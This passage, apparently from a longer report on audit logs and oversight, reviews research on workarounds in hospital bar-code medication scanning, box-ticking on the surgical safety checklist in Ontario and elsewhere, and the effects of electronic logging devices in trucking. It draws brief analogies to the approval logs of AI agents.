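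Markus's explanation about power over data is harder to rule out. At Golden Triangle, the divisional accountants lost the chance to see and explain their figures before headquarters saw them. The northern workaround gave that chance back to the printers and their managers, who could look over a day's work before any of it reached the database. Button and colleagues found no sign that anyone used it to conceal something. But people may value this chance even if they never abuse it, and the arrangement would look the same from outside whether or not they valued it.

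### The case for the system

Bowers and colleagues explain the conflict by distinguishing two ways of ordering work. Workflow from within is the order people create as they do the job, for example when an operator decides what to print next and whom to pass it to. Workflow from without comes from elsewhere, such as a software model in which every process has one operator, a beginning and an end. They don't call the model simply wrong. It described one job at a time, in a form the firm could measure and charge for, but the printers had to juggle many jobs at once. The conflict arose when they had to keep all those jobs moving and also satisfy the model.

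They are also unusually sympathetic to the people who wanted the records. They borrow Suchman's phrase "technologies of accountability" and add that the accountability here was between organizations. The Department was buying printing that it could inspect, and it had good reasons to want that after handing its print shops to a contractor. Dourish (2001) later made the point more broadly in *Process Descriptions as Organisational Accounting Devices*. Systems of this kind sold well despite years of criticism from researchers who studied everyday work, and he suggested that their success might have little to do with how that work gets done.

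Bowers and colleagues allow that a system like this one might be a reasonable solution if several conditions are met. The supplier has to expect the extra work and include its cost in the bid. The customer must not put demands in the tender that will later backfire, and bidders must not make unrealistic promises to win. Everyone involved also has to understand how the staff already organize their work and how an outside system can disrupt it.

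Establishment Printers seems to have failed most of these conditions. London's weekly overtime suggests nobody had planned for enough labor, and the firm had promised live data that two of its three sites stopped collecting. The conditions are sensible, but competitive tendering discourages firms from meeting them. A bidder who includes the cost of logging in its price may lose to one who leaves it out and lets the staff find a workaround later.

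### Records made after the event

The northern administrator made her entries up to a day late, but she was copying notes that the operators had written while they worked. People who have to rely on memory do much worse. *Factors That Influence the Use of Electronic Diaries in Health Care*, a review of research on patients who record their symptoms, reports that on about a third of days, paper diaries contained entries even though the patient had not opened the booklet that day. Some patients filled out their diaries in the parking lot just before seeing the clinician.

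Handwritten records can be reliable when people make them at the time. *Smoothing Effect in Vital Sign Recordings* compared vital signs that hospital staff wrote down after operations with readings from continuous monitors. It found evidence against the suspicion that clinicians make such figures look steadier than they were on postoperative wards, where nurses could measure and write at the same time. According to the paper, errors may increase when staff write from memory, as they might after an emergency during surgery.

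An entry's source is therefore a better guide to its reliability than its date. A late entry copied from a note made on the spot may be more reliable than a prompt one that an operator keyed in under a colleague's name. An entry made before the event, such as a tick on a surgical checklist filled in ahead of time, can't be based on an observation or record of what happened.

The northern sites could have made their record much less misleading by marking each entry as typed from a docket, with the date of the work, the date of typing and the administrator's name. At the monthly meeting, the Department could then have picked twenty jobs and compared the database with the dockets, and the dockets with the firm's paper purchases. These comparisons would have given the Department a real check, but the firm would first have had to admit that it was not capturing data in real time, as the contract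 required.

Some purposes do need a live record. The retailer can't stop a fraudulent refund with a log that someone completes the next morning. Its software can automatically record the AI agent's actions as they happen, but a supervisor has to write down why she approved a refund. If she has to explain forty approvals at the end of her shift, many of the reasons will be guesses, but they will look as reliable in the log as the automatic entries.

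## Hospital bar-code scanning and drug alerts

The northern print shops could log a job the next morning and still send the Department a usable bill, but a nurse has to scan a drug before the patient swallows it to prevent a mistake. A hospital bar-code system is therefore an approval gate as well as an audit log, and it has to work at the bedside.

Before giving a drug, the nurse scans her badge, the drug's package and the patient's wristband. The software compares the package and the wristband with the prescription in the electronic record. If the drug, dose, time or patient doesn't match, it beeps or shows a warning. The nurse can then fetch the right drug, or override the warning and give a reason. She can also override the system when a bar code won't scan. A central database records every warning and override.

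Nurses do the extra work and patients get most of the benefit, although nurses also have good reason to want protection from making a serious mistake.

### From cause to workaround to risk

For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analyzed a month of override logs from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. They linked most workarounds to several causes, and linked one, giving a drug without scanning it, to 19.

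Nurses can't always scan a patient's wristband. It may be missing, chewed or soaked, or the patient may be asleep. As a workaround, some nurses printed extra copies of patients' bar codes and stuck them on doorjambs, clipboards or supply closets, or wore them on a belt ring. The software accepts a copy even if the nurse has picked the wrong one or walked into the wrong room, so the patient may get someone else's drug.

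Another workaround is to scan one package several times. If a patient needs 200 mg and the pharmacy sends four 50 mg tablets, the nurse is supposed to scan all four packages, but it is quicker to scan one of them four times. This is harmless if the tablets are identical, but one may be a different strength, or a different drug that looks similar.

The third involves the computer, which may stay in the hallway because its cart is too big for the room or is plugged into a socket there. The nurse scans the drugs in the hallway, carries them and the scanner to the bed, and scans the patient there. If it is the wrong patient, the warning appears on the computer in the hallway, where she can't see it.

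All three workarounds leave a log that looks normal. When a nurse scans a copied wristband, for example, the log records a successful match. A nurse who overrides the check instead admits that it didn't happen and gives a reason, and committees at these hospitals regularly read the override data. Punishing overrides would give nurses a reason to print more copies of wristbands.

Lichtner and Dowding's *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* helps identify which workarounds matter most. The system can prevent an error only if the nurse completes the checks for one patient at a time, before giving the drug. Scanning a drug afterwards, or preparing several patients' drugs together, removes much of the protection even if the nurse eventually scans everything.

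Koppel and colleagues traced many workarounds to the design of the system or to the hospital's own practices, and they found none that were malicious. Some bar codes wouldn't scan because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the bar code. The study didn't measure how often each workaround occurred or whether it harmed anyone.

### How often nurses work around the scanner

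*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), a study by a Dutch team, measured how often nurses used workarounds in four hospitals. Pharmacy students accompanied nurses on their medication rounds. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the students were recording, a method called disguised observation. After each round, the students compared their notes with the ward's procedures and counted departures as workarounds.

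In *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017) report that student observers watched 272 nurses give drugs 5,793 times, and that 62.7% of these administrations involved at least one workaround. The team had assumed 8% when planning the study. Procedural workarounds, such as not scanning anything at all, were the most common and made up 36% of the cases. Another 28% involved scanning the patient, for example because the patient had no wristband.

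The 62.7% figure measures how often nurses departed from local rules, which varied between hospitals. When a patient needed several tablets of the same drug, two of the hospitals told nurses to scan one and adjust the number by hand, while another told them to scan every tablet. Scanning one tablet could therefore be correct in one hospital and a workaround in another. If a patient was asleep or away, one hospital told nurses to leave the drug at the bedside, register it as given and check at 2 a.m., so nurses who followed the rule would record a dose before the patient had taken it.

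Staffing had the strongest association with workarounds. When a ward had five or fewer patients per registered nurse, nurses used a workaround in 1,412 of 3,167 administrations, or 45%. With six or more, they did so in 2,221 of 2,626, or 85%.

The researchers expressed this difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a workaround are the number of administrations with one divided by the number without. They were about 0.8 on the better-staffed shifts and 5.5 on the others. After adjusting for the time of day, the type of drug and other differences, the researchers estimated that having six or more patients per nurse multiplied the odds by 5.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.90 to 10.83. If the rate of workarounds starts at 45%, multiplying the odds by 5.61 raises it to about 82%, so the odds ratio doesn't mean that workarounds were 5.61 times as common.

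Workarounds were also more common in the evening, occurring in 94% of administrations between 6 and 10 p.m. Nurses with less than two years' experience used them in 60% of administrations and those with more in 63%, which was not a significant difference. This crude comparison suggests that unfamiliarity with the job was not the main problem, so more training for new nurses would probably not have helped much.

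Workload is a plausible cause, since scanning takes time and a nurse with seven patients has less time for each. But the four hospitals, which averaged four, five, six and seven patients per nurse, also had different software and procedures. The analysis allowed for differences between wards and between nurses but didn't include the hospital as a separate factor, so some of the apparent effect of staffing may come from the software or procedures. A hospital could test this by adding nurses to some wards and not others, without changing the scanners.

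### Do workarounds lead to errors?

Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) reported in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* that, in the same observations, the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

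It is harder to say that the workarounds caused the errors. In this study, 78% of the errors were omissions, in which the patient never got the drug. A nurse who forgets a dose is also unlikely to scan it, so if the students counted the missing scan as a workaround, the same forgotten dose would count as both a workaround and an error, creating part of the association. Overwork could also cause both. In its protocol, the team planned to adjust for hospital, ward, day and time, among other things, but not for the number of patients per nurse.

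There is also good evidence that scanning can reduce errors even when nurses skip many of the scans. In *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* (2021), Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues observed six wards of a Rotterdam hospital before and after it introduced bar-code scanning. The share of administrations with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, and potentially harmful errors fell from 44 in 1,490 administrations to 5 in 1,630. Yet nurses scanned the drug only 55.9% of the time and the wristband only 13.6% of the time.

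The improvement can't all be attributed to scanning, because the hospital introduced a dispensing machine at the same time. The machine packed single doses in labeled bags, which could prevent mistakes even if nobody scanned the bags. The study also had no comparison wards, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

Comparing scanned and unscanned drugs after the change gives more direct evidence about scanning. Nurses made errors with 13.0% of the drugs they scanned and 19.5% of those they didn't, and all five potentially harmful errors involved unscanned drugs. Omissions distort this comparison too, since 30 of the 33 were among the unscanned drugs. Without them, the error rates are about 13% and 16%. Nurses may also have skipped the scan for drugs that were harder to give correctly.

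Scanning can't catch some errors. The system in Rotterdam didn't check the number of tablets and couldn't detect how fast a nurse gave an injection or infusion. Nurses gave drugs too fast in 3.4% of administrations before the change and 5.1% after it. Still, Jessurun and colleagues note that in most earlier studies, bar-code scanning reduced errors by 30 to 60%. Scanning seems to work, and workarounds seem to waste part of its benefit, though these studies don't show how much.

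### Warnings that are mostly false alarms

Override logs from the four American hospitals show that nurses had trouble even when they tried to scan. In December 2005, they gave drugs 307,698 times, overriding the drug check in 10.3% of cases and the patient check in 4.2%.

| Check | Overrides in the month | Most common recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 31,772 | Bar code would not scan, cause unspecified (24,620) |
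| Patient | 6,035 | Wristband missing or unreadable (3,631) |

Nurses seem to have made most of these overrides because the equipment or the label had failed, not because they rejected good advice. But when a nurse overrides the scan because of a torn label, the software never checks the drug. The nurses also supplied the reasons themselves, so we can't tell from the log how many overrides were justified.

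Koppel and colleagues also report that in the year from June 2006, 23,828 mismatch warnings at the same hospitals apparently led nurses to change what they were doing, for instance by getting a different drug. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with nearly 38,000 overrides in December 2005, or about 19 overrides for every warning that a nurse acted on. This ratio is rough because the figures come from different periods.

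This ratio creates a risk of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because so many of them don't matter. People who approve repeated prompts from AI coding agents may tire in the same way. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries and found complaints about unnecessary, outdated and unclear warnings. Staff also complained that some scanners made similar sounds for a completed step and a wrong scan. These staff reports show that the problem exists, but not how many real errors nurses miss because of it.

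Suppose a ward's scanners interrupt nurses 200 times a week, 190 times because of a failed scan and 10 times because of a real mismatch. A nurse who overrides every warning without looking will be right 95% of the time. If the hospital fixes the labels and batteries behind 150 of the failed scans, one in five of the remaining 50 interruptions will be a real mismatch. The nurse will have a much better reason to read each warning, and the hospital won't have switched off any checks.

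Repairs of this kind are the safest way to cut alerts, and the hospitals in the American study made some. One hospital system replaced the batteries in all its machines. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to software and hospital policies reduced several workarounds, but they give no before-and-after counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Removing a whole category of warnings is riskier than fixing equipment. Software that warns doctors about drug interactions as they prescribe may produce many warnings that are accurate but too minor to matter. A high override rate isn't enough to identify these warnings, because doctors may also override warnings they have stopped reading. Before removing any, a hospital would need someone with clinical knowledge to review a sample of the overrides and judge how many were appropriate.

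Hospitals can also pressure nurses to scan more. *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) describes an American unit that set each nurse a target of scanning the wristband and the drug at least 95% of the time. Such a target may help where nurses skip scans out of habit. But the scan rate also rises when a nurse scans a copy of the wristband on a doorjamb, so the unit would need someone to watch how nurses scan. Kuitunen and colleagues identify comparing the scanning performance of nurses and units as one of the barriers to using these systems well.

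Workload seems to explain better than false alarms why nurses don't scan at all, especially in the evening and on thinly staffed wards. Failed scans seem to explain most of the recorded overrides, and extra staff wouldn't prevent failures caused by smudged labels. Heavy workloads and failed scans probably also make each other worse, because a nurse with six other patients waiting has less time to scan a label three times.

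## The surgical safety checklist in Ontario

In 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a 19-item checklist to make sure that people in the operating room tell each other what they need to know. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three points. A bar-code scanner can detect that a nurse has picked up the wrong drug, but not whether the surgeon has warned the anesthetist to expect heavy bleeding.

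| Stage | When | Examples of what the team confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before the anesthetic | The patient's identity and consent, allergies, the risk of serious blood loss |
| Time out | Before the first cut | Everyone's name and role, the patient, site and procedure, the surgeon's concerns, antibiotics within the past hour |
| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | Needle, sponge and instrument counts, specimen labels, concerns about recovery |

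The checklist is an approval gate, since the team is supposed to pause until it has finished each stage. It is also a conversation, which needs no paperwork. But Ontario hospitals had to record that the conversation took place, and staff could fill in the record without having the conversation.

### The study that made the checklist famous

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Toronto and Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study covered 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

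Each of these hospitals had a local project leader, its management's backing and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each hospital where its care had fallen short in the first period, visited it and let it adapt the checklist to its own routines.

Part of the improvement is easy to explain, because the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, which would prevent some infections. But at one hospital, 94% of patients received all six of the measured safety steps both before and after the checklist was introduced, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication might account for this, but the researchers couldn't measure how well teams held their briefings. The staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in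 the room made no difference to the results, though staff in the other rooms presumably knew about the study too.

The study had no comparison hospitals. The death rate fell most clearly in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in rich countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance.

### What happened when a whole province adopted it

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly the percentage of operations in which they used a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) treated this as a natural experiment in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They asked every surgical hospital in the province when it had started using a checklist, and had usable data for 101. For each hospital, they compared two three-month periods, one ending three months before it introduced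 the checklist and the other beginning three months after. Across all the hospitals, there were 109,341 operations in the earlier period and 106,370 in the later one.

After adjustment for differences between patients, 0.71% died in the first period and 0.65% in the second. The odds ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). Since deaths were rare, this means the risk fell by roughly 9%, and the data are compatible with anything from about a 20% fall to a 3% rise.

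The interval rules out an effect as large as the one in 2009, when the risk fell by almost half, but not a smaller one that would still be worthwhile. If the checklist caused the 9% fall, it saved over 60 lives in the second period alone, and a 20% fall would have saved about 150. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the checklist saved nobody or a substantial number of people. Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%, but these figures came from administrative records, which can miss complications.

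The hospitals' self-reported compliance with the checklist was 92% in the spring of 2010 and stayed at or above 98% after June of that year.

### How nurses came to tick the boxes in advance

In *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues investigated how one large teaching hospital in Ontario produced its compliance figures. Between 2017 and 2019 they watched 51 operations over 185 hours, questioned twelve nurses on the spot and surveyed surgical staff. Nancy Baxter had also worked on the province-wide study of deaths.

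The researchers found that nurses often ticked every box on the compliance form before the steps had happened. One nurse opened a completed form while the team was still anesthetizing the patient. It listed the debrief, the discussion that ends the operation, as done. The nurses agreed that "we never do debriefs", but whenever they showed the researchers their screens, the debrief boxes were ticked.

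The trouble started with the single percentage that the hospital had to report to the ministry, which linked it to funding decisions. The hospital took this number from the form in the electronic patient record, so it measured how often nurses ticked the boxes, not how often teams went through the checklist. The hospital's managers also aimed to have 100% of charts completed.

The form was hard to fill in honestly. It had all three stages on one page, although hours could pass between them, and at the end of an operation the nurse had to go back through the chart to find the form. Nurses could in principle answer "no", but the software highlighted the "yes" fields in red, and most nurses didn't regard "no" as a real option. One wrote in the survey that the chart could not be completed without a "yes", even if some of the team hadn't taken part.

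If a box was left blank, the nurse who had finished the chart got an error notice, sometimes three weeks later, even if she hadn't been in the room for the step in question. She then had to correct the record or explain the gap in writing. By that time, one nurse said, "you won't remember whether it happened, you'll always say 'yes'". As at the print shops, these records were reconstructed afterwards, but the nurses had no docket to copy from.

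The same nurse could have asked the surgeon, but she expected the answer to be "of course we did". Surgeons generally led the checklist, but nurses had to vouch for it, and the manager went to the nurse if a box was empty. Nurses had no authority to make anyone carry out the checklist. In 51 operations, the researchers never saw a surgeon pause to make sure the nurse could keep track. Staff also described some surgeons as hostile or rude to nurses, with no apparent consequences.

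Nobody audited the figures. The ministry accepted the percentage that the hospital sent, so staff who honestly left a box blank were certain to create work for themselves or others, when a false tick was very unlikely to be discovered. Ticking boxes in advance was still risky for nurses, because falsifying a patient's record is professional misconduct. One nurse said the hospital had tried to discipline colleagues for it but couldn't, because its own software didn't meet the nursing regulator's standards.

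Some of these ticks were ritual compliance, made by nurses who expected the team to do the step later. Ticking the debrief box when teams never held a debrief was closer to falsification. But replacing the nurses would have changed very little, because their replacements would have faced the same form, error notices and surgeons.

### A form that accepts only "yes"

Suppose teams at a hospital hold debriefs after 100 of 1,000 operations, but nurses tick the debrief box for all 1,000. The hospital reports 100% compliance. If nurses keep ticking every box, it will report 100% next year whether every team holds debriefs or none do, so the record can't reveal a problem.

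The online retailer could easily build such a form. Its approval screen might block a refund until the supervisor ticks "I have read the customer's order history". Every approved refund would then have a tick, including those she approved without reading anything. If she could instead choose "not read", give a short reason and still approve the refund, some of the answers would be informative. This would work only if choosing "not read" didn't get her into trouble every time.

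Facey and colleagues recommend that hospitals cut the checklist down to critical items, with one action in each, and decide whether it is meant to jog memories or start conversations. They also recommend giving each stage its own page in the record, so nurses can fill it in as the operation goes along. They further suggest dropping the requirement to chart the checklist at all and ending mandatory reporting.

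The separate pages would remove one reason for ticking early, but a nurse would still be answering for the surgeon. The ministry would lose little by ending mandatory reporting, since a figure that is always 98% or higher gives it almost nothing to act on. Nurses would also no longer have to vouch for people they can't direct. But ending the reports wouldn't get anyone to hold a debrief, and a hospital could let the checklist lapse without any outsider knowing. The ministry would do better to replace the reports with some form of direct observation. Facey and colleagues didn't test any of their proposals.

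### Does ritual use explain Ontario's result?

The two Ontario studies together don't establish that the checklist failed to reduce deaths because staff only pretended to use it. The ethnography covers just one hospital, seven or more years after most of the province had adopted the checklist.

Interviews from 2011 are closer to the relevant period. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues spoke to 51 nurses, surgeons and anesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the checklist inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. An Ontario surgeon said nurses tended to mark it complete because otherwise a manager would ask why the operation had gone ahead. Many interviewees had received little or no training, and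 some had heard about the checklist only through a memo. Yet 97 of the 101 hospitals in the mortality study had reported using a special intervention or educational program to introduce it. Gagliardi and colleagues had invited more than 900 people, so those who agreed to talk may not have been typical. But most of them saw benefits in the checklist, and a few said it had averted incidents.

So poor use was probably common in Ontario from the start, but it is much less clear that it led to deaths. A false record doesn't prove that the team skipped the whole checklist. The stage that Facey and colleagues rarely saw was the debrief, which comes after the checks on identity, allergies, blood loss and antibiotics. If teams were doing those checks properly, missing debriefs are unlikely to explain why deaths didn't fall further.

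Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff completed the checklist fully in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before its introduction, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a full checklist, and no lower for the others. Much of this difference probably comes from which patients got the full checklist, because teams are more likely to skip it in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022) found in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* that 45% of operations with no checklist were emergencies, compared with 18% of those with all three stages.

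Bias in the 2009 study is another serious explanation for the different results in Ontario. If the study's results were partly due to the Hawthorne effect, chance or the other help the hospitals received, then the checklist alone did not halve deaths, and there was no reason to expect it to do so in Ontario. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues noted that no randomized trial had yet shown the checklist to work. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, later reported that randomized trials had found fewer complications and deaths with the checklist, so bias is unlikely to be the full explanation.

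The checklist's true effect may also be small in a rich health system, because hospitals that already confirm the patient's identity and give antibiotics on time have less to gain from a reminder. That would fit the modest fall in Ontario and the uncertain one in the rich countries of the 2009 study. Urbach and colleagues found no greater benefit in hospitals that adopted the checklist early, where they expected more enthusiasm. This is some evidence against half-hearted use as the explanation, although the date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm.

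The last possibility is that the Ontario study ended too soon, since three to six months may not be long enough for a team to change its habits. Scotland's results help with this question because they cover fifteen years.

### Scotland and South Carolina

Scotland also made the checklist compulsory, but introduced it differently. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, by Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, describes a national patient safety program in which local nurses or doctors led the work in each hospital and could adapt it. Staff got training, and hospitals compared their methods at national meetings twice a year. The program also tracked how often each operating room used the checklist and displayed charts of the results where the surgical teams worked.

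South Carolina's program was voluntary. According to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, the organizers invited every hospital in the state to complete twelve steps for introducing the checklist. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compared the 14 hospitals that completed the steps with 44 that did not.

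| Hospitals | How they adopted the checklist | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, 101 | Mandatory public reporting, no required team training | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Scotland, all acute hospitals | Compulsory, with training and local leaders | 0.76% (2000) | 0.46% (2014) |
| South Carolina, 14 that finished | Voluntary twelve-step program | 3.38% (2010) | 2.84% (2013) |
| South Carolina, 44 others | Did not complete the program | 3.50% (2010) | 3.71% (2013) |

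Death rates aren't comparable between places, partly because 61% of Ontario's operations were on patients who didn't stay in hospital, so the changes within each place are more informative. Scotland's death rate would have been about 0.72% in 2014 if the earlier trend had continued. Patients who didn't have operations showed no similar improvement, so the fall wasn't simply due to better hospital care in general. But the surgical part of the program also aimed to prevent infections and blood clots, and Ramsay and colleagues didn't measure how well teams used the checklist. They say they can't prove that the checklist caused the fall.

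Scotland's results also make Ontario's look less unusual. While Scottish hospitals were adopting the checklist, from 2008 to 2010, the death rate fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year. The midpoints of Ontario's two periods were nine months apart, so at Scotland's pace Ontario's death rate would have dropped by about 0.05 points, and it actually dropped by 0.06. The comparison is rough because the Scottish hospitals adopted the checklist gradually and Ontario's drop may be due to chance. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent conflict between the results may come from comparing a change over fifteen years with a change over nine months.

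The South Carolina study had a comparison group, and death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the program began. The difference that then emerged was 22%, close to the largest reduction that Ontario's confidence interval allows. However, the hospitals selected themselves, and those able to finish the twelve steps probably had better management and more interest in safety, which could reduce deaths in other ways. The study also sorted hospitals by whether they had finished by December 2013, when the measurement period ended, so a hospital that ran into difficulties and dropped out would have counted in the comparison group.

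Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, concluded that it won't save lives if teams treat it as "just ticking a box" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2017). That is plausible, but neither study compared teams that used it seriously with teams that didn't. The dispute has continued in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, where Urbach and Justin Dimick argue that the evidence is too weak to be sure the checklist saves lives, while Haynes and Gawande argue that the checklist does save lives.

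The 2009 study probably overstated how much the checklist helps in a rich country, and Ontario's study was too short to detect a modest benefit reliably. Teams may have reduced that benefit by treating the checklist as a formality, but nobody has shown by how much. To find out, researchers would have to watch a sample of operations in many hospitals and check whether deaths fell more where teams used the checklist properly.

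### Colleagues who watch and respond

A Swiss program used observation to improve how teams work, though not to measure deaths. *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance* (Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues, 2022) describes a voluntary pilot in 11 hospitals. Nurses, anesthetists, surgeons and other operating-room staff took a one-day course and then watched colleagues go through one stage of the checklist. Immediately afterwards, the observer told the whole team what she had seen, gave her opinion and asked an open question to invite the team's view.

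The observers recorded 715 stages between November 2020 and March 2021. They gave feedback in 79% of cases, usually in less than a minute. When they didn't, the main reason was lack of time. They reported that teams reacted mainly positively 64% of the time and mainly negatively 1% of the time.

Teams used the checklist in 98% of the observed cases, about the same as Ontario's reported figure, but everyone stopped work for it in only 61%. At the time out, someone read out the patient's identity in 97% of cases, but the team checked it against another source, such as the wristband, in only 45%. At the sign out, someone named the procedure in just 60%. The same program also had hospitals measure checklist use from their own records, counting a stage as applied if staff had completed even one item. That method gave an average rate of 91% and could not have revealed these weaknesses.

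Observation also avoids several of the problems in Ontario. The observer reports what she has just seen, the feedback goes to the whole team instead of one nurse, and nobody has to correct a chart after an unfavorable observation. It also took fairly little work, since the program asked each hospital for only 30 observations. However, surgeons made just 72 of the 715 observations, so the program did less to involve the people who usually have the most authority in the room.

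We don't know whether the feedback worked. The pilot had no control group and didn't track whether particular teams improved. The hospitals had volunteered, and people may behave better when a colleague is watching, so ordinary practice could be worse than these figures suggest. Only 27 of 71 participants answered the final questionnaire. Of those, 63% said they would continue the observations and 52% the immediate feedback.

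An Austrian hospital had tried something similar with observers from its quality department. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) covers 136 operations over 36 days in 2015 and 2016. Observers twice saw staff tick items although nobody on the team had answered. In one case someone mentioned a mismatch about the surgical site, and the time out continued anyway. But observers also found teams that had completed the sign in and forgotten to record it, so the paperwork could understate a team's compliance as well as overstate it.

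Observers rated the time out "very good" on 33% of days in the first year and 59% in the second, but with so few days this could be chance. They gave feedback on the spot and sent a report on each day to the heads of the departments involved. They received five replies to the 36 reports.

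## Automatic monitoring of drivers, hospital staff and factory workers

The Ontario nurses could tick boxes for steps that never happened because the hospital relied on them to make the record. Most logs of AI agents are automatic, so nobody has to fill them in and false entries are much harder to make. Automatic records of human work are older than AI agents, and researchers have studied how truck drivers, hospital staff and factory workers behave when they have less control over what others see of their work.

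### Truck drivers' hours

Tired truck drivers are dangerous, so US law has limited their hours since the late 1930s. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* describes the main limits. A driver can spend at most 11 hours at the wheel, all within a 14-hour window that starts when he begins work. The window normally keeps running while he waits at a warehouse.

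Drivers used to write their hours in a paper log, which inspectors checked at the roadside. A driver who had driven for 13 hours could write down 11. According to Levinson's *'Data Driven' Review*, truckers, their employers and their customers have always got around limits on driving hours when doing so was profitable.

An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to the engine and automatically records when the truck is moving. The driver still enters what he does while it is parked, such as loading or sleeping. The government began requiring the devices in nearly all semi-trucks on December 18, 2017, and enforced the rule strictly from April 2018. It had estimated that they would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

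*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined what happened instead. Many large trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The study used eight of these companies as a comparison group for smaller ones, which were more likely to have waited until the devices were required. It covered four million roadside inspections, and every crash serious enough for federal records, from January 2017 to September 2018.

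Compliance with the limits on driving hours improved a lot after the federal government required monitoring devices in trucks. *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, a University of Arkansas summary of the study, reports that companies with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Small companies' crashes didn't fall and may have risen.

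The researchers also wrote an article for the trade magazine MHL News, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, which gives simple before-and-after figures from an earlier version of their analysis.

| Measure | Independent owner-operators | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | 10.6% before, 6.0% under strict enforcement | Very few before or after |
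| Unsafe driving violations per week | Up 43% (248 to 356) | Up 6.5% |
| Crashes per week | Up 11.6% | Slightly down, possibly by chance |

Scott and colleagues explain this as offense displacement, a criminology term for people switching to another offense when they can no longer get away with the first. Most of these drivers are paid for what they deliver, often by the mile. Suppose a driver gets 60 cents a mile and plans to drive for 11 hours at 60 miles an hour, which would earn him $396. If a warehouse keeps him waiting for five hours, he has only nine hours of his window left, enough for 540 miles and $324. With a paper log, he could have written that his day started later. An ELD prevents that, but he can recover most of the lost money and still have a legal log by driving at 70, which takes him 630 miles and earns him $378.

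The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, is now reconsidering its limits on drivers' hours. Its *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026) describes two pilot programs to study whether drivers are safer with more control over their schedules, for example by letting them pause the 14-hour window.

The evidence for displacement is good but not conclusive. The researchers allowed for the amount of freight, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, so a busier year is unlikely to explain everything. But their data end less than nine months after the mandate began, and the records include unsafe driving only if an officer saw it.

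CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* reports an objection from an analyst, Bryan, who found a dramatic fall in speeding violations across the industry. He compared the eight months after April 1, 2018 with the eight months before, which cover different seasons, whereas Scott and colleagues compared the same months in two years. Violations can also fall across the industry while rising at small companies. Bryan's explanation for the fall is compatible with displacement. Trucking companies often buy ELDs as part of a larger system that can report speed to the office, and drivers slow down when the office can see their speed. An independent driver has no office watching him, so he can still make up time by speeding.

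*DOT*, a FreightWaves article, describes a Transportation Department report to Congress on whether the mandate made the roads safer. By the department's count, the share of driver inspections that found an hours violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.77% four years later. But the department couldn't isolate the mandate's effect on safety, because the hours rules had also changed in 2020, the pandemic had brought exemptions, and a new drug and alcohol database had come into use.

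### Who else reads the log

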